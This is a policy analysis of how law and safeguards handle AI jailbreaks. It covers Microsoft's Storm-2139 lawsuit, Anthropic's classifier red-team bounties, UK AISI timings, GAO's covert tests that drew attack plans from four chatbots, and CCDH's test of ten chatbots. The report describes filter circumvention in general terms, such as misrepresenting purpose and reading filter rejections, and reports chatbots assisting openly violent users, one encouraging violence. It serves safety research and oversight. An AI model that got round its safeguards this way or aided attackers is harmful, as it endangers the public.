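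Henderson and Lemley see several obstacles to using the law against bypassing copyright access controls against a jailbreak. The model's answer is probably not a copyrighted work. A refusal limits what the model will write rather than controlling access to an existing work, and people sometimes get past refusals by accident. A developer could argue that its model has memorised copyrighted books and that its guardrails keep users from reaching them. But AI companies are being sued over their use of such books and would not want to admit that their models store them.

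Researchers worried about section 1201 asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption, and the Justice Department also called for one. In 2024 the Office found an exemption unnecessary because, in its view, neither getting past a model's guardrails nor retraining the model to avoid them is circumvention under section 1201. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so its next decisions are due in 2027. Courts could still disagree with its reading. If they follow it, section 1201 will not apply to jailbreaking a model, whether the person doing it is an honest tester or is trying to build a weapon.

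### Microsoft against Storm-2139

Microsoft tested several of these laws when it sued a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that the group used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft does not allege in its complaint that anyone sought help with a weapon.

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that customers' API keys, the long random strings their software uses as passwords, were being used to generate prohibited images. It concluded that thieves had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know how they had obtained every key, but its public account, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources.

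According to Microsoft, some members created the tools, others adapted them and sold access at various prices, and the rest used them. The tools included an image-making program with a simple interface, and a relay server that passed users' requests to Azure using the stolen keys. The program also showed when Microsoft's filters had rejected a request, which Microsoft says helped the group work out how to get past them. Less skilled users could therefore buy a way around the safeguards.

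Microsoft pleaded seven claims:

| Claim | Conduct alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Azure's computers without authorisation |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Getting past the key system and content filters |
| Section 1201, trafficking | Supplying tools and services designed for circumvention |
| Trademark law | Distributing images with data that named Microsoft as their source |
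| Racketeering law | Running a joint enterprise based on fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with Microsoft's computers |
| Tortious interference | Disrupting customers' contracts by using up their funds |

None of these claims is for breach of contract, even though the complaint describes Microsoft's contractual rules at length, including a term in its customer agreement that forbids customers to work around a product's technical limitations. Microsoft does not explain the omission, but the likely reason is that the defendants used other people's keys and so may never have agreed to the terms. The claim for tortious interference rests only on the contracts of the customers whose keys the group stole. The lawsuit is therefore consistent with Henderson and Lemley's observation that nobody had gone to court to enforce these terms.

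The CFAA claim is strong because the keys were stolen and Azure is open only to customers who identify themselves. The trespass claim is less certain. In California the owner has to show an injury to the computer itself, but Microsoft sued under Virginia law, and Henderson and Lemley consider the law outside California less clear.

Microsoft's use of section 1201 is more unusual. The company says that the copyrighted work is its own software, including the software that runs the content filters, and that the defendants bypassed the measures controlling access to it. It does not claim copyright in the images or in anything the model had memorised. The keys look like an ordinary access control. But Microsoft also argues that getting past the filters opened parts of its software that would otherwise have been closed, which is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Office's view of guardrails.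 If a court accepted Microsoft's argument about the filters, a provider might be able to use section 1201 against a jailbreaker with a valid account.

Microsoft asked for either its actual losses or between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million for each of the two section 1201 claims. It also asked for the defendants' profits, triple damages under the racketeering law, and injunctions.

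Microsoft filed the case in Virginia in December 2024 against ten people it could not name. The court let it seize a website the group relied on, and by 27 February 2025 Microsoft had identified four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against one of them, an Illinois resident, for the time being, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries.

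Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the case, reports the seizure but no judgment. The case could end like *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), in which the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction. A court can give a default judgment when defendants do not answer the claim. Such a judgment in the new case would not really test Microsoft's reading of section 1201, because nobody would have argued against it.

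After the seizure, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members. This is good evidence that the lawsuit disrupted the group and helped Microsoft gather information. The evidence for Microsoft's claim that the lawsuit had a powerful deterrent effect is weaker. Some members reacted by publishing the lawyers' personal details, and Microsoft gives no figures on whether such attacks became rarer.

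Microsoft says the group would have kept its access beyond September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys. This technical measure therefore shut the group out about three months before the lawsuit began, but weeks after Microsoft first noticed the problem. Someone looking for help with a weapon could have received a great many answers in those weeks.

Storm-2139 was also easier to sue than a lone attacker would be. It was a business with customers, a website that could be seized and members who could turn on one another. A person who signs up under a false name, asks a few questions and leaves gives a provider very little to sue or seize.

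### Honest testers have more to lose

The rules pose little threat to a determined attacker, but they may still frighten researchers, who are easy to find and have careers to lose. Henderson and Lemley argue that the terms may discourage good-faith research without hindering bad actors. They cite the licence for Llama 3.2, a downloadable model Meta released in September 2024. The licence forbade users to intentionally circumvent safety measures and made no exception for research.

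Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You" and collect. At the time, researchers were testing whether such models would reproduce copyrighted works. They complained about the chilling effect, and Midjourney removed the term. Some AI researchers take even commercial restrictions seriously. According to a news report that Henderson and Lemley cite, a prominent researcher left Google because the company had allegedly trained a model on text from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied it. These cases show that terms can influence conscientious people, but nobody has counted the safety studies that researchers abandoned because of them.

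Researchers may have more to fear from losing their accounts than from lawsuits. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* describes how platforms turned to their terms of service after courts narrowed the CFAA. In the best-known case, Meta suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson and colleagues at New York University, who were collecting data on how it handled political advertising in 2020 and 2021. Damages for breach may be close to zero, but it is much less clear what a researcher can do if a platform blocks their account. Closing accounts, the cheapest penalty for a provider, therefore works well against a researcher with one account and a reputation, but poorly against a criminal who can buy another account.

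Shayne Longpre and colleagues have proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems in good faith. The legal part would protect them from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts. NIST's recommendation also covers both. A promise not to sue would be of limited use on its own, because a researcher without an account can't test a hosted model.

Atkinson would similarly exempt nonprofits that mainly do scientific research from strict enforcement of bans on copying websites. Some providers already authorise particular testers in advance or pay bug bounties for reports of flaws, but the provider chooses who may look and often what they may look for.

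An attacker could also use a safe harbour as cover, since anyone can claim to be doing research. Providers could reduce this risk by requiring testers to register beforehand and report what they find privately, and by limiting tests on the most dangerous subjects to people whose credentials they have checked. These conditions would exclude some capable amateurs, but that seems reasonable for tests of safeguards against mass-casualty weapons. A clause that bans all unauthorised testing makes it more likely that an attacker will find a flaw before anyone reports it.

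### Laws that bind the provider

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate the companies that make the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing and reducing CBRN risks from their most capable models. Penalties are more likely to deter a large company than an attacker, because the company has a known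 address, money to pay a fine and a business it wants to keep. However, the fine for a first violation in either state is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's threshold.

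## Controlled tests of the safeguards behind the bans

Fines and lawsuits come after the user has read the answer. To test whether safeguards can block the answer, providers and governments authorise skilled people to attack those safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for the classifiers that restrict answers on CBRN topics.

### How Anthropic builds a classifier

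*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a written list of rules, called a constitution, which guides the production of training examples for a classifier. The list names harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless categories keep the classifier from learning to block chemistry in general. The list is a little like a usage policy, except that customers don't agree to it.

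A language model without trained refusals writes these example questions and answers for every category. Software then translates and rewords them and adds known kinds of jailbreak, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised forbidden requests. Anthropic mixes in harmless material collected from contractors and trains the classifier, which is also a language model, on the whole set. If a new danger appears, the company can amend the list and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

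The original design used two classifiers. One read the user's input before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and estimated after each token whether the full answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Providers have to judge where to set that threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more innocent users. A larger classifier catches more harmful answers at the same rate of false alarms, as Sharma and colleagues found, but it costs more to run on a great many conversations.

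### The first bounty

For its first large test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and roughly 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on the testers' own accounts, so it may be too high.

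An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers submitted 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required all of that detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best tester reached six only by combining several reports. Testers succeeded on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all.

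The scores for the partial successes were probably too high. Most of the best reports benefited from automated grading that gave credit to long answers full of loosely relevant technical detail. But the bounty paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail, so testers had little reason to look for a better one. Anthropic also described the system's design to the testers and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed, something a novice attacker could not easily learn.

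One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the software around the classifier turned out to have a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Better training of the classifier would not have fixed the bug.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards in place | Share of attacks that succeeded |
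|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unguarded model gave few harmful answers, probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters. Still, the classifiers made a large difference against people trying to get around the safeguards, while trained refusals made little. Most of Klyman's examples of usage policies shaping models involved refusals, so enforcing a written ban by training the model to refuse looks weak against a determined misuser.

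The system that withstood the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which no provider could accept in a product. Anthropic then built a second version with smaller classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds missing from the training data, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

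No human testers had attacked this second version, so as of January 2025 neither system had shown both a good result against human testers and a tolerable refusal rate.

### The second generation

Testers broke a more usable version of the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made about 695,000 attempts and found 13 serious jailbreaks, each of which got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions in at least half the detail. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. The design was vulnerable because its second classifier saw only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the question.

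Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found only one jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours. But the new classifier cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic put a cheaper one in front of it and sent only suspicious conversations to the expensive one.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model performs those calculations anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

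| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious jailbreaks | Running cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest gain. The refusal rate is also low, at 0.05%, but a service with ten million requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them, mostly from innocent people, because very few customers want help making a nerve agent.

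The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it appears in the table, because the counts are small. If the final version were as easy to break as the first design, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The bounty's questions and payments also changed over time. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But nobody in the bounty had found one for the plain two-stage version either, and experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

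Cunningham and colleagues also have some evidence on whether layers of defence fail together. Mistakes overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. So an added layer helps most when it works from different information, and a second filter of the same type may add little.

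OpenAI also screens in two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first tier only checks whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempted jailbreaks.

### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the leading companies' models and measures how much expert effort it takes to jailbreak them. It found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) puts the time at about ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one.

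The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as an improvement between model generations. That is fair for the two models compared, but the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Protection also depends heavily on the subject. Davies reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. This fits the stricter treatment of mass-casualty weapons, but it also means that many other bans in a usage policy have much weaker safeguards, even though they are worded just as firmly.

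More capable models are not reliably safer. In Davies's data, a model's score on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences. Two providers can therefore publish nearly identical weapons bans but back them with safeguards of very different strength.

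In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength once software can do much of the searching.

### From a tester's hours to an attacker's

Testers can fail thousands of times without consequence. In the last of Anthropic's bounties, they averaged about 114 attempts an hour, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, or roughly 3,400 attempts at the average rate. A customer who sent that many suspicious requests would give the provider many chances to notice and close the account.

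When a good classifier forces an attacker to keep trying, a written ban may be most useful for giving the provider clear grounds to cut the attacker off before an attempt succeeds. Neither helps much if the first attempt works, and an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts. The bounties did not measure how well the ban and the classifier work together, because testers carried on after the classifiers had blocked them.

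The measured times also apply only to the first person who finds a jailbreak. Anyone who buys or copies it afterwards may need only minutes. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139 sold less skilled users a ready-made way around Microsoft's image filters, so a market for this already exists. A provider can fix a jailbreak it knows about, but private sellers have a strong incentive to keep theirs secret.

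The testers' motives also differ from those of real attackers. A $15,000 prize attracts capable people, but a government weapons programme could spend far more, and a lone attacker might give up after an evening. Anthropic chose the testers partly for their ethical judgement. Their results are decent evidence about the classifiers but a poor guide to how many dangerous people would keep trying.

Getting past a filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would struggle to use the answers from either attack. But the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

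Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to relate their results to making a real weapon, which they treat as a series of steps. Based on their best tester's six out of ten, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Multiplying these chances gives about a 0.6% chance of getting a detailed answer at every step if there are ten steps, and less than one in 25,000 if there are twenty.

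They call the model illustrative, and it relies on the doubtful assumption that success at one step is independent of success at the next. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because the same trick works at every step. An attacker can also ask again or find a missing step somewhere else. But the model also leaves out the laboratory work, where someone who has every answer may still fail.

Uplift tests, which measure how much a model helps people do a task, are a separate kind of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one from the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. Participants had 16 hours for a research task. One of the two tasks concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared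 with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The exercise suggests that the model saves researchers much reading and computer analysis, but it doesn't show that anyone could build what the researchers designed.

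### Safeguards in 2026

These tests matter more now that Anthropic's models are stronger. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The company sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Claude Mythos has looser ones. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

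When Fable 5's classifier detected a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. An innocent user who triggers the classifier therefore gets a weaker answer rather than none, so the provider can tolerate more false alarms. This approach is safe only if the older model's help is acceptable.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Both models returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That is a good rate, but it applies to only one known technique. Even with that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

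Meanwhile, the biology safeguards were stopping too much legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the removed blocks had been false alarms, as Anthropic intended, the change helped biologists a great deal while giving attackers very little. The size of the cut also shows how much legitimate work a provider may block while it is unsure which requests are dangerous.

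Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in September because the model was better at cyberattacks. It accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. The company said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. However, AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Governments still need the provider's cooperation to measure safeguards, at least before release.

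By November, Anthropic had given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Such evaluators could test safeguards before release without applying for access each time, though they still work at Anthropic's invitation.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that AI companies should slow down enough to make their models safe. He wrote that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not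 yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson).

The release pause is separate from another decision in the same essay, to delay training the next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two and notes that Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic's other current models remain on sale. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

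The pause costs Anthropic sales, so it is better evidence of what the company really thinks of its classifiers than a favourable test result would be. A filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one, so the pause doesn't mean the existing classifiers have stopped working. Anthropic had tightened its written ban on CBRN weapons less than three weeks before the essay, but it would not release the new models with the classifiers as they were.

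## Tests by investigators posing as ordinary users

People working with the company's permission had tested the classifiers that Amodei found inadequate. Covert testers sign up like any other customer, so they also test the monitoring and human review that should catch suspicious accounts. GAO tested four chatbots this way in spring 2026. A few months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, had worked with CNN to test ten.

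Covert testers usually break the provider's rules on unauthorised testing, so a private researcher who copied GAO's method would risk losing their accounts.

### How GAO ran its tests

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and harm the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public on 18 November, gives the results. After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: building a homemade bomb to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. They selected the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO calls them platforms A to D and does not disclose which was which.

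Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO describes as common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO kept the prompts secret, but Anthropic conceded in a reply quoted in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. This suggests that the investigators used that technique, among others.

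The 12-hour figure is an upper limit on the time it took to produce a whole plan, so it isn't directly comparable to the hours experts need to find a jailbreak. GAO also warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Neither scenario involved a CBRN weapon, so the tests provide little evidence about the strictest safeguards, which have held up much longer against specialists.

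Representatives of one company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and said that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections toward something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, replied that the safeguards had still failed because the investigators got the information they wanted.

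The company's count is puzzling because the three thirds it reports add up to the whole, leaving no share for the harmful answers. Perhaps the harmful answers were too few to affect such rough fractions. Or the company may have counted as benign some answers that were dangerous only in combination, in which case a classifier that judged one exchange at a time would have had little to detect. If the roughly 100 refusals all went to one account in less than a day, the provider had plenty of warning.

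### Whether the plans would have worked

A chatbot can write a confident-sounding plan that would fail, so GAO asked experts which parts of the plans it could safely check. The investigators then did their own research, carried out surveillance and interviewed specialists. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the specialists was a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. In an interview filmed by GAO and reported by FedScoop, Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

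The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro reports that in one case the roads were in the wrong place, and in another the surroundings would have made the targets hard to see. Such errors might have foiled an attacker who relied entirely on the chatbot, but one who visited the site, as the investigators did, could have noticed them.

Expert opinion is good evidence that the instructions were sound, but weaker evidence that someone could have carried them out, because an attacker would still have to obtain the materials, assemble a device without being injured and avoid the police. GAO concluded that its investigators could have caused grave harm if they had been malicious and had gone through with the plans, but most of the practical difficulty lies in going through with them.

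The sample was also very small. ABC News notes that the investigators tested each platform only once. If a day's effort got past the safeguards only half the time, all four tests would still succeed about 6% of the time. The results are therefore unlikely if the safeguards usually hold, but four tests are too few to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 100% one or to rank the four products.

### What the platforms did afterwards

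One platform locked the investigators' account, but only after giving them the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) describes both incidents, relaying reporting by the news channel MS NOW.

Locking an account can come too late, as it did here, when the investigators already had their plan. The company had enough evidence and the contractual right to lock the account but acted too slowly, so a stricter weapons clause would not have helped.

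A person who reviews flagged accounts the next morning is too late to stop a user who finishes in 12 hours. The provider would have to limit or suspend the account automatically after a run of suspicious requests and have a person review the decision later. Innocent users, including novelists and security researchers, would sometimes lose access for a day, so a provider might reserve this for the few subjects where one good answer could do great damage.

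### The companies' objections

The companies accepted that people can extract dangerous information from their products but disputed parts of the report. According to Raw Story, their most substantial objection was that GAO had no control group to show whether investigators could have found the same material with a search engine.

On the web page for its report, GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. That is plausible, because chatbots are good at gathering scattered facts and fitting them together. But GAO timed only the work with chatbots. To measure the time saved, it would have needed a second group of investigators with the same task and deadline but only a search engine, and experts to grade both sets of plans without knowing which group had produced them.

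The objection that this help is easy to find elsewhere has no bearing on whether the safeguards worked. All four companies forbid such help, and all four platforms at first withheld some of it. If it were so easy to find that giving it did no harm, the companies would have little reason to refuse. Their refusals suggest that they, like GAO, think a ready-made plan is worse than its scattered parts.

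All four companies also said they had improved their products since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by the time the report came out, so GAO's findings are a poor guide to how any particular current model would respond. But companies can make this reply to almost any government test, since officials need months to check and publish results while developers release models every few weeks or months. Only a new test could show whether the improvements were large enough, and the companies offered no results from comparable covert tests of their own.

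Grok's maker, which called itself SpaceXAI in its reply, said that GAO had used a paid American account. According to Raw Story, the company said such accounts have a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. This policy makes some sense, because most paying customers are harmless and a payment card makes them easier to trace than someone with a free account. But because the rules differ, GAO's result for Grok may not apply to free accounts or to users in other countries.

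However, the reply is closer to an admission than a defence when the misuser is determined. Anyone planning a serious attack can afford a subscription, and some could pay with a stolen card. If paid accounts get looser moderation, attackers have a reason to buy one. Payment is also a much weaker check than verified access.

Anthropic also told GAO that it could not verify the findings, Mascaro reports, and it disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop. The objection to the comparison is reasonable, because GAO ran one test per platform and used two different scenarios. Anthropic could not verify the findings partly because of GAO's secrecy, which also prevents independent researchers from repeating the work. GAO could hardly publish the prompts, but it did share its findings with companies that asked for them, ABC News reports. Privately giving each company the full transcripts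 of the tests on its own models would let it check the findings without helping attackers.

Anthropic also said that it layers its safeguards because any single one can fail. This is standard and sound advice, but GAO's investigators faced all the layers that an ordinary customer faces and still got what they wanted on all four platforms.

### Ten chatbots and an openly violent user

The testers in CCDH's study posed as users planning violent attacks, then openly asked about places to target and weapons to use, according to CCDH's own account, copied in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. They also hinted at their motives through racist remarks, antisemitic ideas, political grievances and the vocabulary of incels (an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them), according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

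The testers gave clues to a harmful motive instead of inventing an innocent one, so they were asking for help rather than trying to get around the bans. Without the clues, many of the questions would have been harmless. Plenty of people want to know where a politician's office is, but the question means something different when the person asking has just expressed hatred of that politician. The study tested whether a chatbot would connect the hatred to the question.

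Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers created accounts for imaginary 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Some of the boys lived in the United States and others in Ireland, according to the news story *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

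CCDH scored each chatbot on how often it assisted the user and how often it refused. It also recorded whether the chatbots discouraged or encouraged violence. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses.

| Chatbot | Assistance | Discouragement or encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses | No consistent discouragement |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% | No consistent discouragement |
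| ChatGPT | Assisted in more than half | Occasionally discouraged violence |
| DeepSeek | Assisted in more than half | Occasionally discouraged violence, but wished one user a happy shooting |
| Character.AI | Assisted in more than half | Encouraged violence in 7 cases |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | Assisted in more than half | No consistent discouragement |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half | No consistent discouragement |
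| Claude | Refused in more than half | Discouraged violence in 76% of responses |

ASIS reports that Claude often added the details of a crisis or suicide prevention helpline to its refusals. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, was the only product that explicitly urged users to commit violence.

These differences are too large to come from the written rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid customers to use their models for violence, yet Claude refused most of the time while Gemini and ChatGPT mostly helped. The companies' training and filters are a more likely explanation. A chatbot may answer a boy who has all but said he is planning an attack, even if its maker bans violence outright.

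The percentages need careful interpretation, because CCDH's "assisted" is a much lower bar than GAO's "viable". A chatbot could fail CCDH's test by giving a publicly listed address, whereas GAO's experts judged whether a complete plan would work. Perplexity is built to search the web and summarise what it finds, which may partly explain its score of 100%. An ordinary search engine would probably have done just as badly. The scoring also ignores how useful a chatbot is, so one that refused every question would have got a perfect score.

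The testers posed as boys, and a chatbot with stricter safeguards for children might help an openly violent adult even more readily. The tests are also a year old, and most of these companies have since updated their products.

### Refusing once and refusing repeatedly

CCDH's study mainly measured whether a chatbot refuses when a user asks for forbidden help without trying to hide why. GAO measured what happens when the user keeps trying after a refusal. A product can do well on one test and badly on the other. Claude had the best record in CCDH's study, but a few months later it was one of the four platforms that gave GAO's investigators a usable plan.

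The two results can't show how much the persistence mattered, because the questions were different, the models had probably changed, and GAO's investigators were adults who had a working day to spend. They still show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a product will resist a determined misuser, since it measures how the product responds to people who stop after being refused.

Good default refusals and quick account closures could prevent some attacks by impulsive or openly violent users, even if both were useless against a patient attacker. An angry teenager who asks a question on impulse may drop the idea after a firm refusal and a helpline number, or at least lose a convenient source of advice. A reviewer can also easily recognise an openly violent user, so the provider can enforce its ban without guessing at intent.

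GAO's tests more closely resemble an attempt by someone who knows the rule and means to break it. They may exaggerate the danger from an average would-be attacker, who could be less organised than a team of federal investigators. But a real attacker would not have to stop after 12 hours or stay with one platform.

One experiment could measure both kinds of refusal. Researchers would use the same scenarios and the same version of each model, first asking plainly and then giving testers a fixed number of hours to get past any refusal. They would repeat each test several times, give another group only a search engine, and record when the provider limited or closed each account. Those account records would show most directly what the ban achieves, but neither study reported this information in a way that allows comparison between providers.

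### What Hassan wants Congress to do

GAO's report ends with observations rather than recommendations, so the proposals that followed are Hassan's own. She announced a legislative push on AI safety in a press release of 18 November, carried by Targeted News Service. Her office says she had already helped introduce a bill on extreme risks such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks by foreign adversaries. Mascaro reports that she is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks.

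According to Raw Story, Hassan wants companies to have adequate safeguards before they release a model, and to tell the police when they see illegal activity. She also wants a continuing process for updating the protections.

Much would depend on what counts as adequate. If the standard required that no skilled tester could get an attack plan out of a model in a day, all four platforms GAO tested would have failed in spring 2026. A standard based on plain requests would be much easier to meet, but it would miss the weakness GAO found. Lawmakers could instead set a different standard for each subject, with the strictest for weapons that could kill thousands of people. Officials would also need the right to test a model before its release, which they can now do only if the developer agrees.

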